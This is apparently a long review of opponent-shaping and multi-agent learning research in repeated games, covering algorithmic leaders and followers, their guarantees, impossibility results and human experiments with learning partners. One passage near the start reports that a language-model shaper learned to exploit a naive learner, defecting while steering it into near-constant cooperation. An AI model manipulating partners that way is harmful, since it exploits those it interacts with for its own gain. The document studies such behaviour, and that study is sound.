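| Leader and partner | Leader | Partner | Partner's payoff under mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
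| LOLA with a copy of itself | −1.04 | −1.04 | −2 |
| LOLA with a naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2 |
| M-FOS with a copy of itself | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2 |
| M-FOS with a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2 |
| Language-model shaper with a naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |

LOLA's naive partner earns less than LOLA but still does better than it would with another naive learner. The naive partners of M-FOS and the language-model shaper are worse off. The language-model shaper's partner ends up cooperating almost every time while the shaper almost always defects, although the partner could earn at least 1 a round by defecting. This is worse for the partner than extortion, under which it would still earn more by cooperating than by defecting. In this position, a no-regret learner would go back to defecting.

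The partners used in training strongly influence the result. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners when it trains against them, and learns reciprocity when it trains against another M-FOS agent. Lu and colleagues obtained reciprocity by starting with naive partners and gradually replacing them with copies of the agent. A single method can also produce both behaviours. Lee and colleagues' 2026 update rule exploits a naive learner but cooperates with its own copy.

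The leader's goal also matters. In the last row of the language-model results, the shaper led its partner to mutual cooperation only because Garcia Segura and colleagues had raised the shaper's own payoff for that outcome from 3 to 6. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. That made cooperating the shaper's best move whatever the partner did, so the shaper had no reason to respond to defection and the partner could exploit it by defecting.

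### What the leader has to know

The methods also differ in what they require the leader to know about its partner, which limits where anyone can use them.

| Method | What the leader uses |
|---|---|
| LOLA | The partner's strategy settings (or a model fitted to its moves), its payoffs, its learning rule and its step size |
| M-FOS | Both players' strategies in matrix games; the state of the game and both players' rewards in the Coin Game |
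| SHAPER | Its own record of play |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimates of how much each outcome is worth to the partner |
| Language-model shaper | The payoff table and the moves so far |

LOLA suits simulations in which the designer can inspect both programs, but elsewhere its assumptions may be wrong. *COLA* (2022) points out that the step size LOLA assumes may differ from the partner's real one, and that LOLA treats every partner as a naive learner, even another LOLA agent. In the worked example above, a leader that overestimated its partner's step size would cooperate even though the partner learned too slowly to make that worthwhile.

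Advantage Alignment requires the partner's payoffs, though not access to its program. In a bargaining game where players normally know only their own valuations, Duque and colleagues made all valuations public, because otherwise the method would have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners. A real negotiator would have to estimate the partner's valuations and could get them wrong.

SHAPER and the language-model shaper need the least information during play, but they have to practise beforehand against partners that learn much as the eventual partner does. Lee and colleagues estimate that training M-FOS to cooperate with copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma takes around 2.8 million learning runs. That much practice is possible with software partners, which a designer can reset and rerun, but not with people, so a leader meant for people would have to practise on a model of how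 they learn.

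## The case for following, with a guaranteed minimum

Every leader strategy described so far depends on a guess about how the partner learns, and the leader does badly when the guess is wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather gets little cooperation from a learner that can't remember its own last move. In chicken, Bully crashes in every round if the partner never swerves.

A follower can begin without such a guess. It watches what the partner does and plays the best response. If a partner in chicken swerves at random in three rounds out of ten, swerving averages 1.95 and driving on averages 1.75. A follower will learn from the partner's past moves that swerving is better, while Bully keeps driving.

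A clever partner can exploit a follower. In matching pennies, a partner who knows that the other player uses fictitious play can predict every choice and win every round. The follower then averages −1, whereas tossing a coin would have averaged 0. A follower therefore needs a guaranteed minimum payoff as well as a way to learn.

### Three guarantees

Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out what such a player should guarantee. Earlier researchers had asked a learner to settle on a fixed strategy, and to make it a best response if the partner settled too. Powers and Shoham objected that settling can lower a player's payoff. In their version of chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns 4, the swerver earns 1, and both earn 2 if both swerve. Two players who take turns swerving average 2.5 each, while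 two players using the same fixed strategy can't average more than about 2.08.

Their own criteria concern payoffs. The designer chooses a target class of partners, a permitted shortfall ε and a permitted risk of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average payoff must then meet three conditions:

1. **Targeted optimality:** against any partner in the target class, it is within ε of what the best response to that partner would earn.
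2. **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it is within ε of the lowest payoff the player gets in any Nash equilibrium, leaving out equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
3. **Safety:** against anyone at all, it is within ε of the security level.

The learner must reach these levels within a number of rounds that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes in the payoff table and the range of the payoffs.

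In the three games from the first section, the conditions require the following payoffs, minus ε. The compatibility row is based only on single-round equilibria.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimality, if the partner cooperates at random 60% of the time | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Compatibility | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Safety | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Compatibility rules out the bad equilibrium in the assurance game. In chicken, it guarantees no more than safety does, because in one of the equilibria the player gives way and earns 1.5.

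### An algorithm that tries leading first

Powers and Shoham's algorithm, MetaStrategy, meets the three conditions when the target class is all stationary partners, meaning those who draw every move from the same fixed odds. It goes through four phases:

1. For a set number of rounds, it plays the mixed commitment that would earn it the most from a best-responding partner. This is Bully with mixtures allowed.
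2. It continues for another set period. Whenever its recent average is below what the commitment should earn, it gives up with a small probability each round and switches to a best response to the partner's past moves.
3. It then picks a strategy for the rest of the game. If the partner's move frequencies at the start and at the end of this trial are nearly the same, it treats the partner as stationary and plays a best response to the whole record. If they differ and the commitment is paying off, it keeps the commitment. Otherwise it plays a best response to the partner's recent moves.
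4. From then on, it checks its average at regular intervals. If the average has dropped below the security level by more than a small margin, it plays the move or mixture that guarantees the security level until the next check.

Suppose the strategy plays chicken against the partner who swerves three times in ten. It starts by driving on, earns 1.75 on average instead of 3.5, and eventually gives up. Because the partner still swerves at the same rate, the strategy settles on swerving. Against a learner that comes to give way, it keeps driving on and earns 3.5.

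When two copies play each other, both drive on at first and crash. In phase 2 each gives up at random, so one will probably give up before the other. If each gives up with probability 1% a round, the chance that both give up in the same round is about one in 200.

When several responses are almost equally good for the algorithm, it picks the one that is best for its partner, which helps copies of the algorithm reach the better equilibria. Powers and Shoham proved that the number of rounds needed is proportional to (b/ε)³ × 1/δ, where b is the range of the payoffs and ε is the permitted shortfall. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of rounds by eight.

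MetaStrategy played in a round-robin tournament with six other learning algorithms and four fixed strategies, over a large collection of games. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted toward the score. MetaStrategy earned the most against every opponent except itself. Against the fixed strategies, all the learners did about equally well. The mixed Bully did well against learners but finished near the bottom in self-play, where MetaStrategy came a close second to an algorithm called Hyper-Q.

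### Partners who remember

MetaStrategy misses any cooperation that depends on the partner's memory. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, it first commits to defecting, so tit-for-tat defects from the second round on. Because tit-for-tat then defects in nearly every round, MetaStrategy classifies it as stationary and keeps defecting, earning 1 a round when steady cooperation would have earned 3.

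Powers and Shoham (2005), in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, widened the target class to partners whose next move depends only on the last *k* rounds. Tit-for-tat is one such partner, with *k* = 1. Another, with *k* = 2, cooperates unless the follower defected in both of the last two rounds.

The best response to such a partner is a plan covering several rounds. Against the partner with *k* = 2, the follower does best by alternating between defecting and cooperating. It never triggers the punishment and averages 4 points a round, more than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. Other plans lose points at first. Suppose the partner defects if the follower defected in any of the last five rounds. A follower that has been defecting must cooperate five times, scoring nothing, before the partner cooperates. It is then five points behind a follower that kept defecting, and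 it makes up the difference in three rounds. A follower that tried cooperating for only four rounds would never receive the reward.

Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a player moving between situations, which here are records of the last *k* rounds. Each move earns a payoff and leads to a new record, with probabilities that depend on the partner's rule. Once the follower has estimated those probabilities, well-known methods find the best plan.

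The follower has to see what the partner does after each possible record, and the number of records grows exponentially with their length. With two moves per player, there are 4 records of one round, 1,024 of five rounds and more than a million of ten. Learning also takes longer when the partner rarely makes some moves. In Powers and Shoham's theorem, the learning period depends on the number of records divided by the smallest probability the partner gives to any move.

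Their 2005 algorithm, Manipulator, keeps the structure of MetaStrategy, but it looks for the best repeating sequence of moves and opens with a version of Godfather instead of Bully. In the tournament it earned the highest payoff of any algorithm in self-play, and it came first in nearly every game. Godfather did better in the prisoner's dilemma and in a relative of chicken. Powers and Shoham attribute this to Godfather sending a clearer signal, because it doesn't explore, and waiting longer for the partner to adapt. That persistence hurt it in games where one player has to adjust to the other.

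Manipulator also needs to know both players' payoffs from the start, because it makes an offer. A player that only followed would need to know just its own payoffs.

### Estimating how far back the partner looks

A follower rarely knows *k*. *Efficient learning of multi-step best response* (2005) assumed that it does, and found that the error could then be small in a simple prisoner's dilemma test. Chakraborty and Stone require only an upper limit on *k*. Their algorithm keeps a separate table of the partner's past behaviour for every memory length up to the limit, and compares each table with the next longer one. If the partner remembers two rounds, a three-round table predicts no better than a two-round table, while a one-round table predicts worse.

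Suppose a partner with a one-round memory cooperates with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the last outcome. A table without memory has to make do with one number. The best it can do is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.25 after two of the four outcomes. The follower must decide whether a gap of that size is real or just chance, so it compares the gap with a threshold:

threshold = √((2 ÷ visits) × ln(4 ÷ ρ))

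"Visits" is the number of times the follower has seen the record, and ρ is the accepted chance of error in each comparison. With ρ = 0.001, the threshold is 0.41 after 100 visits, so a gap of 0.25 could still be due to chance. The theorem's guarantee applies once the threshold falls to half the gap, 0.125, which takes about 1,060 visits. If the limit on the partner's memory is ten rounds, the algorithm then picks the right memory length with a probability of at least 98.9%.

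If we assume the same gap for longer memories, and that the follower can visit every record without wasted rounds, the total grows like this:

| Partner's memory | Possible records | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 4 | About 4,200 |
| 2 rounds | 16 | About 17,000 |
| 5 rounds | 1,024 | About 1.1 million |
| 10 rounds | 1,048,576 | About 1.1 billion |

An algorithm that explores up to the memory limit must do all the exploration in the last row, even when the partner remembers only one round. This was the main drawback of the algorithm in Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*. Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm needs enough visits only to records as long as the partner's actual memory.

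Chakraborty and Stone compared their algorithm with the older one in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where each round has eight possible outcomes. The learner's two partners defected if it had defected in any of the last five rounds, and the upper limit on memory length was ten rounds. There are 32,768 possible five-round histories and more than a billion ten-round ones. Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm found the right memory length in about 2,000 rounds and played nearly optimally by round 16,000, far sooner than the worst-case bound suggests. It needed about 30,000 rounds when the partners moved at random half the time, because many more histories could then occur. The older algorithm was still exploring at random when the test ended.

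If nobody knows a limit, Chakraborty (2014), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, suggests choosing a very large one. Chakraborty, Agmon and Stone (2013) reduce the exponential growth by describing the past with a few features. For example, if a partner responds only to how often the follower defected in the last ten rounds, the follower has 11 cases to learn about instead of a million. But the follower must know in advance which features might matter.

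The safety guarantee also had to be corrected. After the 2010 paper appeared, Chakraborty and Stone found that their algorithm could settle on a wrong model of a partner outside the target class and earn less than its security level indefinitely. The new version periodically checks its average payoff and, if it is too low, plays safe until it recovers. In chicken, for example, a follower that has averaged 1.3 over 1,000 rounds must swerve for another 1,000 to raise its average to 1.4.

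The published version of this algorithm settles on an equilibrium of the single round when it plays a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Chakraborty and Stone note that a designer could choose a better equilibrium of the repeated game. Powers and colleagues' algorithm aims for the highest total payoff when it plays its copy, but Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents*, object that this assumes the copies have already agreed on a plan.

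### A partner who never forgives

Bounded memory isn't enough to make a partner learnable. In an example from Powers and Shoham's 2005 paper, a follower in the prisoner's dilemma faces a partner who either always cooperates or plays grim trigger. Both strategies cooperate until the follower defects, so the follower can tell them apart only by defecting. If the partner plays grim trigger, that one defection ends the cooperation for good.

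| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Follower never defects | 3 | 3 |
| Follower defects once to find out | 1 | 5 |
| Best response | 3 | 5 |

In the second row, the follower keeps defecting after the experiment because by then that is the best it can do against either partner. No strategy matches the bottom row in both columns. A follower that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to experiment averages 2 and 4, one point short of the bottom row in each column. With any other odds, it falls more than one point short in one of the columns.

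Grim trigger needs only one round of memory, provided the partner can remember its own last move. It defects if either player defected in the previous round, so its own defections keep the punishment going. All the theorems above therefore need an assumption that excludes it:

| | Assumption that excludes grim trigger |
|---|---|
| Powers and Shoham, 2004 | Partners in the target class ignore the past altogether |
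| Powers and Shoham, 2005 | The partner responds only to the follower's moves, or gives every move some probability after every record |
| Chakraborty and Stone, 2010 | After any opening moves, the follower can still reach the best long-run payoff |
| Chakraborty and Stone, 2013 | Whatever plan the follower uses, its long-run payoff doesn't depend on where it starts |

The condition in the last row is stronger than it needs to be. Taken literally, it excludes even tit-for-tat, because a follower who cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection earns 3 or 1 depending on how the game began. Chakraborty and Stone say the condition simplifies the analysis and don't consider it a limit on their algorithm.

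Powers and Shoham also propose lowering the target, so that the follower has to match only the highest average it could still reach whatever the opening moves were. Against grim trigger that average is 1, so a follower who experiments and loses the cooperation still meets the target.

Partners who almost never forgive cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the partner returns to cooperation with probability 1 in 1,000 each time the follower cooperates alone. The follower has to cooperate for about 1,000 rounds, losing a point in each, before it can expect to see any difference from a partner who always defects. It then needs another 500 rounds of mutual cooperation to recover the lost points. The theorem covers this partner, but the learning period is longer for partners who are less likely to forgive.

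### Why no learner can adapt to everyone

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cautious follower can protect itself from grim trigger by never defecting. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give a game with no cautious choice. These are the follower's payoffs:

| | Partner: left | Partner: middle | Partner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
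| Up | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays left until it sees Down, then plays right forever. Another plays middle until it sees Up, then also plays right forever. Whichever move the follower makes first, one of these partners will switch to right. If the follower picks that move by coin toss, it averages 1.5 against either partner, whereas the correct move would have earned 2. Loftin and Oliehoek consider such partners less far-fetched than they sound, because a partner may well retreat to a safe option when the other player behaves unexpectedly.

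They then asked whether learning becomes possible if the partner never punishes past moves forever. They call a partner open-ended if a follower who commits to one move forever will get the same long-run average payoff after any history, so early mistakes do no lasting harm. Fictitious play is open-ended in games where the players share the same payoffs, although it doesn't have bounded memory.

Even so, they proved that no learning algorithm succeeds with every open-ended partner. In the game they use, both players choose among N moves and earn 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. For any algorithm, there is an open-ended partner against whom its expected long-run average falls short of the best single move by at least

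½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where N is at least 3 and δ can be as small as we like. The shortfall is about 0.06 with 3 moves and 0.32 with 10, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of moves grows.

The proof constructs a partner that exploits whichever weakness the algorithm has. In the game with ten moves, for example, matching by luck earns 0.1 on average.

Some algorithms eventually settle on one move. Against a partner who chooses at random, there is a round by which such an algorithm is 99% certain to have settled, and at least one of the ten moves has a 10% or smaller chance of being the one it settles on. A partner can play at random until that round, then play this unlikely move whenever the algorithm has just played it and keep playing at random otherwise. The algorithm has usually settled on a different move, so its expected average payoff is at most 0.21, whereas it would have earned 1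 by committing to the unlikely move.

Other algorithms never stop experimenting. The partner knows the algorithm, so it can work out how long the follower is likely to keep its current move. It plays at random for that long and would match the follower from then on. Every move would therefore earn 1 if the follower held it long enough, but the follower keeps switching too early and averages about 0.1. On each new trial, the partner waits until the chance that the follower is still playing the same move is half what it was on the previous trial, so the total chance that the follower ever keeps a move until the matching starts stays small.

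An algorithm can also choose at random whether to settle or keep experimenting. If it is likely to settle, the partner uses the first trick, and if it is likely to keep experimenting, the partner uses the second. With ten moves, the proof's bound is lowest for an algorithm that keeps experimenting with probability 0.44, and that algorithm still falls short by about 0.36.

None of this contradicts the results on bounded memory. If a partner looks back only five rounds, a long enough trial shows what a plan is worth, and the necessary length doesn't depend on how long the players have already been playing. Against a fictitious player, the necessary length grows with the history. After 100 rounds of Up in the game above, the follower must play Down for about 100 rounds before the partner responds, and after 10,000 rounds of Up it takes about 10,000. Loftin and Oliehoek's partner requires an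 even longer trial. A follower that knows its partner uses fictitious play can plan for the delay, and Munoz de Cote and Jennings study how to do this in *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games*.

The theorem leaves more room for cooperation than the paper's title suggests. Each algorithm fails against some partner, but that partner has to know the algorithm in detail and behave very strangely. If the partner has the same payoffs as the follower, it loses about 0.9 a round for as long as it plays at random, and gains nothing in return. When chance determines whether the algorithm settles, there may be no computer program that can act as this partner. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner that is also a program.

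Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that the partner adapts only when it has a reason to. In one version, the partner uses the simplest program that is a best response to its beliefs. A partner who is certain that the follower will play Up would then always play Left, because including a threat to switch would make its program longer and earn it nothing. In another version, partners differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Some ignore the follower, others respond to players who never change, and others respond to those responders. Loftin and Oliehoek had no algorithm with guarantees under either assumption and left finding one to future work.

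### The leader's reply

Even with these guarantees, a leader can still prefer to face this kind of follower. In Powers and Shoham's tournament, the mixed Bully earned more against MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy did against a copy of itself, because MetaStrategy "will always yield to BullyMixed". In chicken, MetaStrategy swerves and gets 1.5 while the leader gets 3.5. Swerving is the best response to a partner who always drives straight, and 1.5 is also the security level, so the follower meets every guarantee with the lowest payoff those guarantees allow.

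Learning about partners with memory doesn't fix this. An extortioner looks back only one round, and a follower can win back its cooperation after any history. It therefore meets Chakraborty and Stone's 2010 condition, and the best response is to cooperate in every round. Against an extortion factor of 3, a follower that learns this will average close to 1.91, while the leader averages 3.73. Targeted optimality makes the follower predictable, so the leader can search the target class for the strategy whose best response gives the leader the highest payoff, and play it. Chakraborty and Stone acknowledge that any algorithm that does as well as possible against one class of players can be exploited by another class.

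Some designers build learners that refuse unfair outcomes, but the safety guarantee allows little refusal. In chicken, a follower refuses by driving on, and it loses half a point each time the leader doesn't swerve. With a permitted shortfall of 0.05, it can do this in one round out of ten. A leader that always drives on then still averages 3.25, which is more than the 3 it would get if both players always swerved.

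## How people teach each other and learning algorithms

Most of the leaders and followers described so far are programs or idealised players. A person in a repeated game might follow, by repeating what has worked or best-responding to the partner's record, or might notice that the partner is learning too and make use of it. The learning models that economists usually fit to experimental data allow only for following. They describe average behaviour fairly well, but the players in them never give up payoff to change what a partner will expect.

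### A learning model with teachers in it

Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong added teachers to a learning model in 2002. Its followers use a rule called experience-weighted attraction, which keeps a score for each move. After every round, the player reduces the old scores a little, adds the payoff it earned to the score of the move it made, and adds to every other move's score a fraction of what that move would have earned.

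The learning rule keeps a score for each move, and moves with higher scores become more likely. After each round, the player adds the payoff received to the score of the move played, and a fraction of the payoff the other move would have earned to that move's score. If the fraction is one half, a player who cooperates with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma adds 3 to the score for cooperating and 2.5 to the score for defecting, which would have earned 5. If the fraction is zero, only actual payoffs count, as in Q-learning without memory. If it is one, the rule comes close to fictitious play, because a move earns the same credit whether or not the player made it.

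The rest of the population is sophisticated, meaning that they know some partners learn by this rule, and they forecast what those partners will do and best-respond to the forecast. Each also estimates, possibly wrongly, how many other players are sophisticated. Some look only one round ahead. Others compare plans for all the remaining rounds, including how their early moves will affect the learners, and only these far-sighted players teach.

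Camerer and colleagues first estimated the share of sophisticated players in a guessing game, in which each player tries to name the number closest to a set fraction of the group's average. They classified about a quarter of newcomers and about three quarters of experienced players as sophisticated. The game rewards forecasting but gives players little chance to teach, so the researchers turned to a repeated trust game. In it, a borrower meets a series of lenders, each of whom has seen how the borrower treated the earlier ones. Keeping the money pays best in any single round, but repaying at first makes later lenders more willing to lend.

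In the reputation theory from the section on Bully, an ordinary borrower repays in early rounds so that lenders keep suspecting that the borrower is an honest type. In the teaching model, lenders only have to notice that lending has been profitable, without reasoning about types. Camerer and colleagues found that their teaching model predicted people's choices better than a version of the reputation theory in which players make mistakes, more often when a mistake loses them little. In 2006 the same three economists extended the test to 28 sessions of trust games and entry games, which resemble the chain store game. The teaching model again fitted much better than the equilibrium models, and most of the long-lived players were estimated to be sophisticated.

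These results depend on fitting models to choices. A borrower who repays early and defaults at the end may be thinking about what lenders learn or what they infer, or may just be copying earlier borrowers. To identify teaching, an experimenter needs to know what the person expected the partner to do at the time.

### Asking players what they expect

Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, had people state their expectations before every move. Their game is a reduced duopoly with three moves for each player:

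| | Column: X | Column: Y | Column: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: X | 40, 52 | 22, 46 | 40, 52 |
| Row: Y | 35, 40 | 10, 20 | 44, 46 |
| Row: Z | 40, 52 | 30, 60 | 40, 52 |

Y is the leading move and Z is the following move. The game has three pure-strategy equilibria. The payoffs are 44 and 46 if the row player leads, 30 and 60 if the column player leads, and 40 and 52 if both play X. As in chicken, both players do badly if both try to lead, earning 10 and 20. The players' combined payoff is 90 under either leader and 92 if both play X, so successful teaching changes how the payoff is divided without increasing the total.

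The experiment had 76 participants and lasted 30 rounds, and everyone knew the number of rounds in advance. Forty people kept the same partner, while 36 were randomly paired each round. Before moving, each person estimated the percentage chance of each of the partner's possible moves. A scoring rule awarded up to 8 points for accuracy, and risk-neutral people earned the most on average by answering honestly. This reward was small compared with the game's payoffs, so people had no strong reason to choose moves that made their partners easier to predict.

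With stated beliefs in hand, Terracol and Vaksmann could work out each person's best response in each round and count the departures from it:

| Share of moves that were not a best response to stated beliefs | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Row players | 33% | 38% |
| Column players | 43% | 28% |

Column players departed from the best response to their beliefs more often with a fixed partner than with strangers, while row players did so about equally often in both settings. In fixed pairs, column players led when their beliefs called for another move in 6.6 of 30 rounds, compared with 4.0 among strangers. They avoided following when following was the best response in 10.0 rounds, compared with 5.8.

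Terracol and Vaksmann attribute the difference to how much each player gains by leading. Compared with both playing X, leading earns the column player 8 more points a round and the row player only 4 more. But when the partner is already trying to lead, each player gains 14 points a round by becoming the leader instead of the follower, and the row player loses less in a clash (20 points, against 26 for the column player). So the payoffs gave column players more reason to start a contest, but they don't explain why row players didn't fight back harder.

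A statistical model of the choices estimates the strength of the teaching motive. In fixed pairs, column players acted as if leading once, instead of playing X, would bring them about 3.5 extra points in the next round, with the effect shrinking by a little under half in each round after that. Early in the game this adds up to nearly 8 points. They also acted as if following once would reduce their future payoff by about 3.5 points. A column player who is sure that the partner will play either Y or Z, and who cares only about the current round, should lead if the chance of the partner leading too is below 24%. Adding the estimated future effects, and leaving out the model's allowance for liking a move for its own sake, raises that limit to 57%. Among strangers, the estimated gain in the next round from leading was less than a fifth as large.

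### Error, fairness and stubbornness

The pattern of departures from the best response suggests that they weren't all mistakes. People usually make fewer mistakes when mistakes lower their payoffs more, but the most common departure, leading when following was best, also lowered the player's payoff the most. It made up 44% to 50% of all departures, depending on the player's position and the matching. Mistakes should also be about as common with a fixed partner as with strangers. Teaching has less time to benefit the teacher near the end of a game, and needless leading fell more steeply between the first and last five rounds in fixed pairs than among strangers, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.08).

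Concern for fairness can't explain the column players' behaviour, because they were pushing towards the most unequal of the three equilibria. If anything, fairness worked against them, since the row player's preferred outcome gives the two players almost the same amount. Among strangers, that outcome made up 90% of the equilibria reached in the last ten rounds.

Stubbornness is harder to rule out. Someone who just likes the leading move would play it against strangers too, so comparing the two groups rules out that kind of stubbornness. The players' stated beliefs are further evidence. After making a move, people in fixed pairs put the chance that their partner would best-respond to it 6 to 11 percentage points higher than the partner's record suggested. People playing strangers showed no such effect. This suggests that people with a fixed partner expected their own moves to influence that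 partner, which a merely stubborn player would have no reason to consider.

Retaliation could still explain these results, however. A column player who resents being made to follow, and leads to punish the partner, would also give up payoff only when the partner stays the same from round to round, so that player would look like a teacher in nearly all of these tests. Terracol and Vaksmann also had to drop three of the 20 fixed pairs because four people gave clearly inconsistent beliefs or never varied their moves or beliefs. This makes sense for the statistics, but the rule could exclude someone who led in every round, who would be an ideal example of commitment.

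Kyle Hyndman, Erkut Ozbay, Andrew Schotter and Walter Ehrblatt also asked players for their beliefs, but they studied timing in games with a single equilibrium in fixed moves. A player who settles on the equilibrium move before expecting the partner to do the same gives up payoff in the meantime, presumably to get the partner to follow. The researchers call the first member of a pair to settle the teacher and the other the learner, and they found that teaching helps pairs reach equilibrium sooner. The labels are rough, because someone has to settle first even when neither player is teaching, and only the lag between moves and beliefs shows that the first player gave up payoff by settling early. The teacher in these games leads the partner to the only equilibrium in fixed moves, whereas Terracol and Vaksmann's players disagreed about which equilibrium to reach.

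### What teachers won from their partners

Terracol and Vaksmann analysed 17 fixed pairs. The row player ended up leading in six, and the column player in another six. In two pairs, both players settled on X, and the remaining three reached no stable outcome.

The two groups of six seem to have differed in how persistent the column player was. Where the column player became the leader, they had led against their own stated beliefs in 26% of rounds, or about eight rounds. Where the row player won, the column player had done so in only 12%, or about four rounds (p = 0.051). The row players' persistence didn't differ reliably between the groups. Over the 30 rounds, the outcome that favours the column player occurred 6.2 times per fixed pair, compared with 2.8 times for each player among strangers. So persistent teachers did tend to get the outcome they wanted, which left their partners earning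 30 a round instead of 40 or 44.

It is less clear that the teachers earned more over the whole game than they would have by following. Terracol and Vaksmann report which outcome each pair reached but don't make that comparison. If all eight rounds of needless leading had ended in a clash, a column player would have lost 208 points compared with following. The player would then have needed 15 rounds of earning 60 instead of 46 to make up the loss, which is half the experiment.

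### People against five learning programs

When two people play each other, each may be teaching and learning at once. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, avoided this by having people play against programs with known learning rules. Each person ran a firm in a duopoly for 40 rounds. The two firms chose quantities at the same time, the price was 109 minus the total quantity but never below zero, and each unit cost 1 to make. A firm's profit was therefore its own quantity times (108 minus the total quantity), as long as the total was at most 109.

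| Outcome | Person's quantity | Program's quantity | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Both hold back | 27 | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| Person leads, program best-responds | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| Both produce as if in full competition | 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the person's commitment payoff, which equals what the person would earn if both firms held back. The program earns half as much.

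The programs used these rules:

- **Best response** produces whatever would have been best against the person's last quantity.
- **Fictitious play** does the same against the person's whole record.
- **Imitation** copies whichever firm earned more in the last round.
- **Reinforcement** chooses quantities with probabilities that grow with the profits they have earned, and gives nearby quantities some of the credit.
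- **Trial and error** moves its quantity up or down by 4, carries on if its profit rose and turns back if it fell.

All the rules except reinforcement are predictable, so Dürsch and colleagues added random noise to them. People knew they faced a computer with a fixed rule but not which rule. In all, 681 people took part: 550 over the internet, 81 in an internet version that showed only the previous round, and 50 in a laboratory in Bonn. Many played more than once. Laboratory players earned money in proportion to their profits (about 10 euros each), while internet players competed only for places on a high-score table.

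These are the average quantities in the main internet group:

| Program | People's average | Program's average |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 |

People produced far more than the equilibrium quantity of 36 against every program, and every program except the imitator gave way to some extent. First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296 a round against best response, fictitious play and trial and error. They did worse against reinforcement, and against the imitator they made less than half as much as against the first three. People who came back did better, and their average against best response and fictitious play rose above 1,296. (The internet players among them could choose to face the same program again, which helped.)

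A person can lead the best-response program quickly and with little loss. Someone who jumps from 36 to 54 while the program still produces 36 earns 972 in that round, which is 324 less than at the equilibrium, where both produce 36. The program then drops to 27, and the person earns 162 more than at the equilibrium each round, which recovers the loss in two rounds. Fictitious play changes more slowly. If it has seen ten rounds of 36 and has no other information, the person must produce 54 for 20 rounds before a round of leading earns as much as the equilibrium. A person who wants to lead it therefore does best to start immediately. In the experiment, people's advantage over the best-response program appeared almost immediately, while their advantage over fictitious play grew gradually.

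### Better than leading

Some people did more than hold a high quantity. One player facing the best-response program repeated a cycle of four quantities, with small variations. The profits below leave out the program's noise:

| Person's quantity | Program's quantity | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

One player flooded the market with 108 units, which drove the program out for a round, and then took large profits while the program gradually returned. This cycle averaged 1,520 a round, more than the commitment payoff of 1,458. The best possible cycle, which is hard to compute, is 108, 68, 54 and 41 units and averages 1,522. The player's comments included "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

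Players facing the reinforcement program made up 52 of the top 100 and nine of the top ten. Luck played a large part in the high scores. The best player earned an average of 2,117 by roughly best-responding to a program that had settled on a quantity of about 10. That player was a first-timer who could see only the previous round and described the method as a rule of thumb. A high score against a learner is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of teaching.

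Dürsch and colleagues have a better test of whether people influence the program. They simulated a player who knows exactly what the program is about to do, noise included, and plays the best response to it, ignoring any effect on later rounds. No human could forecast that well, so a person can earn more than this player on average only by influencing the program. Returning players earned more than the simulated player against the best-response, reinforcement and trial-and-error programs, less against fictitious play, and far less against the imitator.

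A simpler measure counts people as leading if they produced at least 50 in 36 or more of the 40 rounds. Against best response, 19% of first-time players and 32% of returning players led. Against trial and error, the share rose from 14% to 25%, and against the other three programs it fell slightly. People who just liked producing a lot would have no reason to do so more often against the programs that gave way. Still, the measure doesn't distinguish people who held firm on purpose from those who never thought about the program, and the player who chose 55 in all 40 rounds could have been either.

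### Why the imitator could not be led

A leader in this game needs a partner that answers a high quantity with a low one. Suppose the person produces 54 while the imitator produces 36. They earn 972 and 648, so in the next round the imitator copies the 54, and both earn nothing. If the person then best-responds with 27, the person earns 729 and the imitator 1,458. Because the imitator earned more, it stays at 54, and the person has become the follower.

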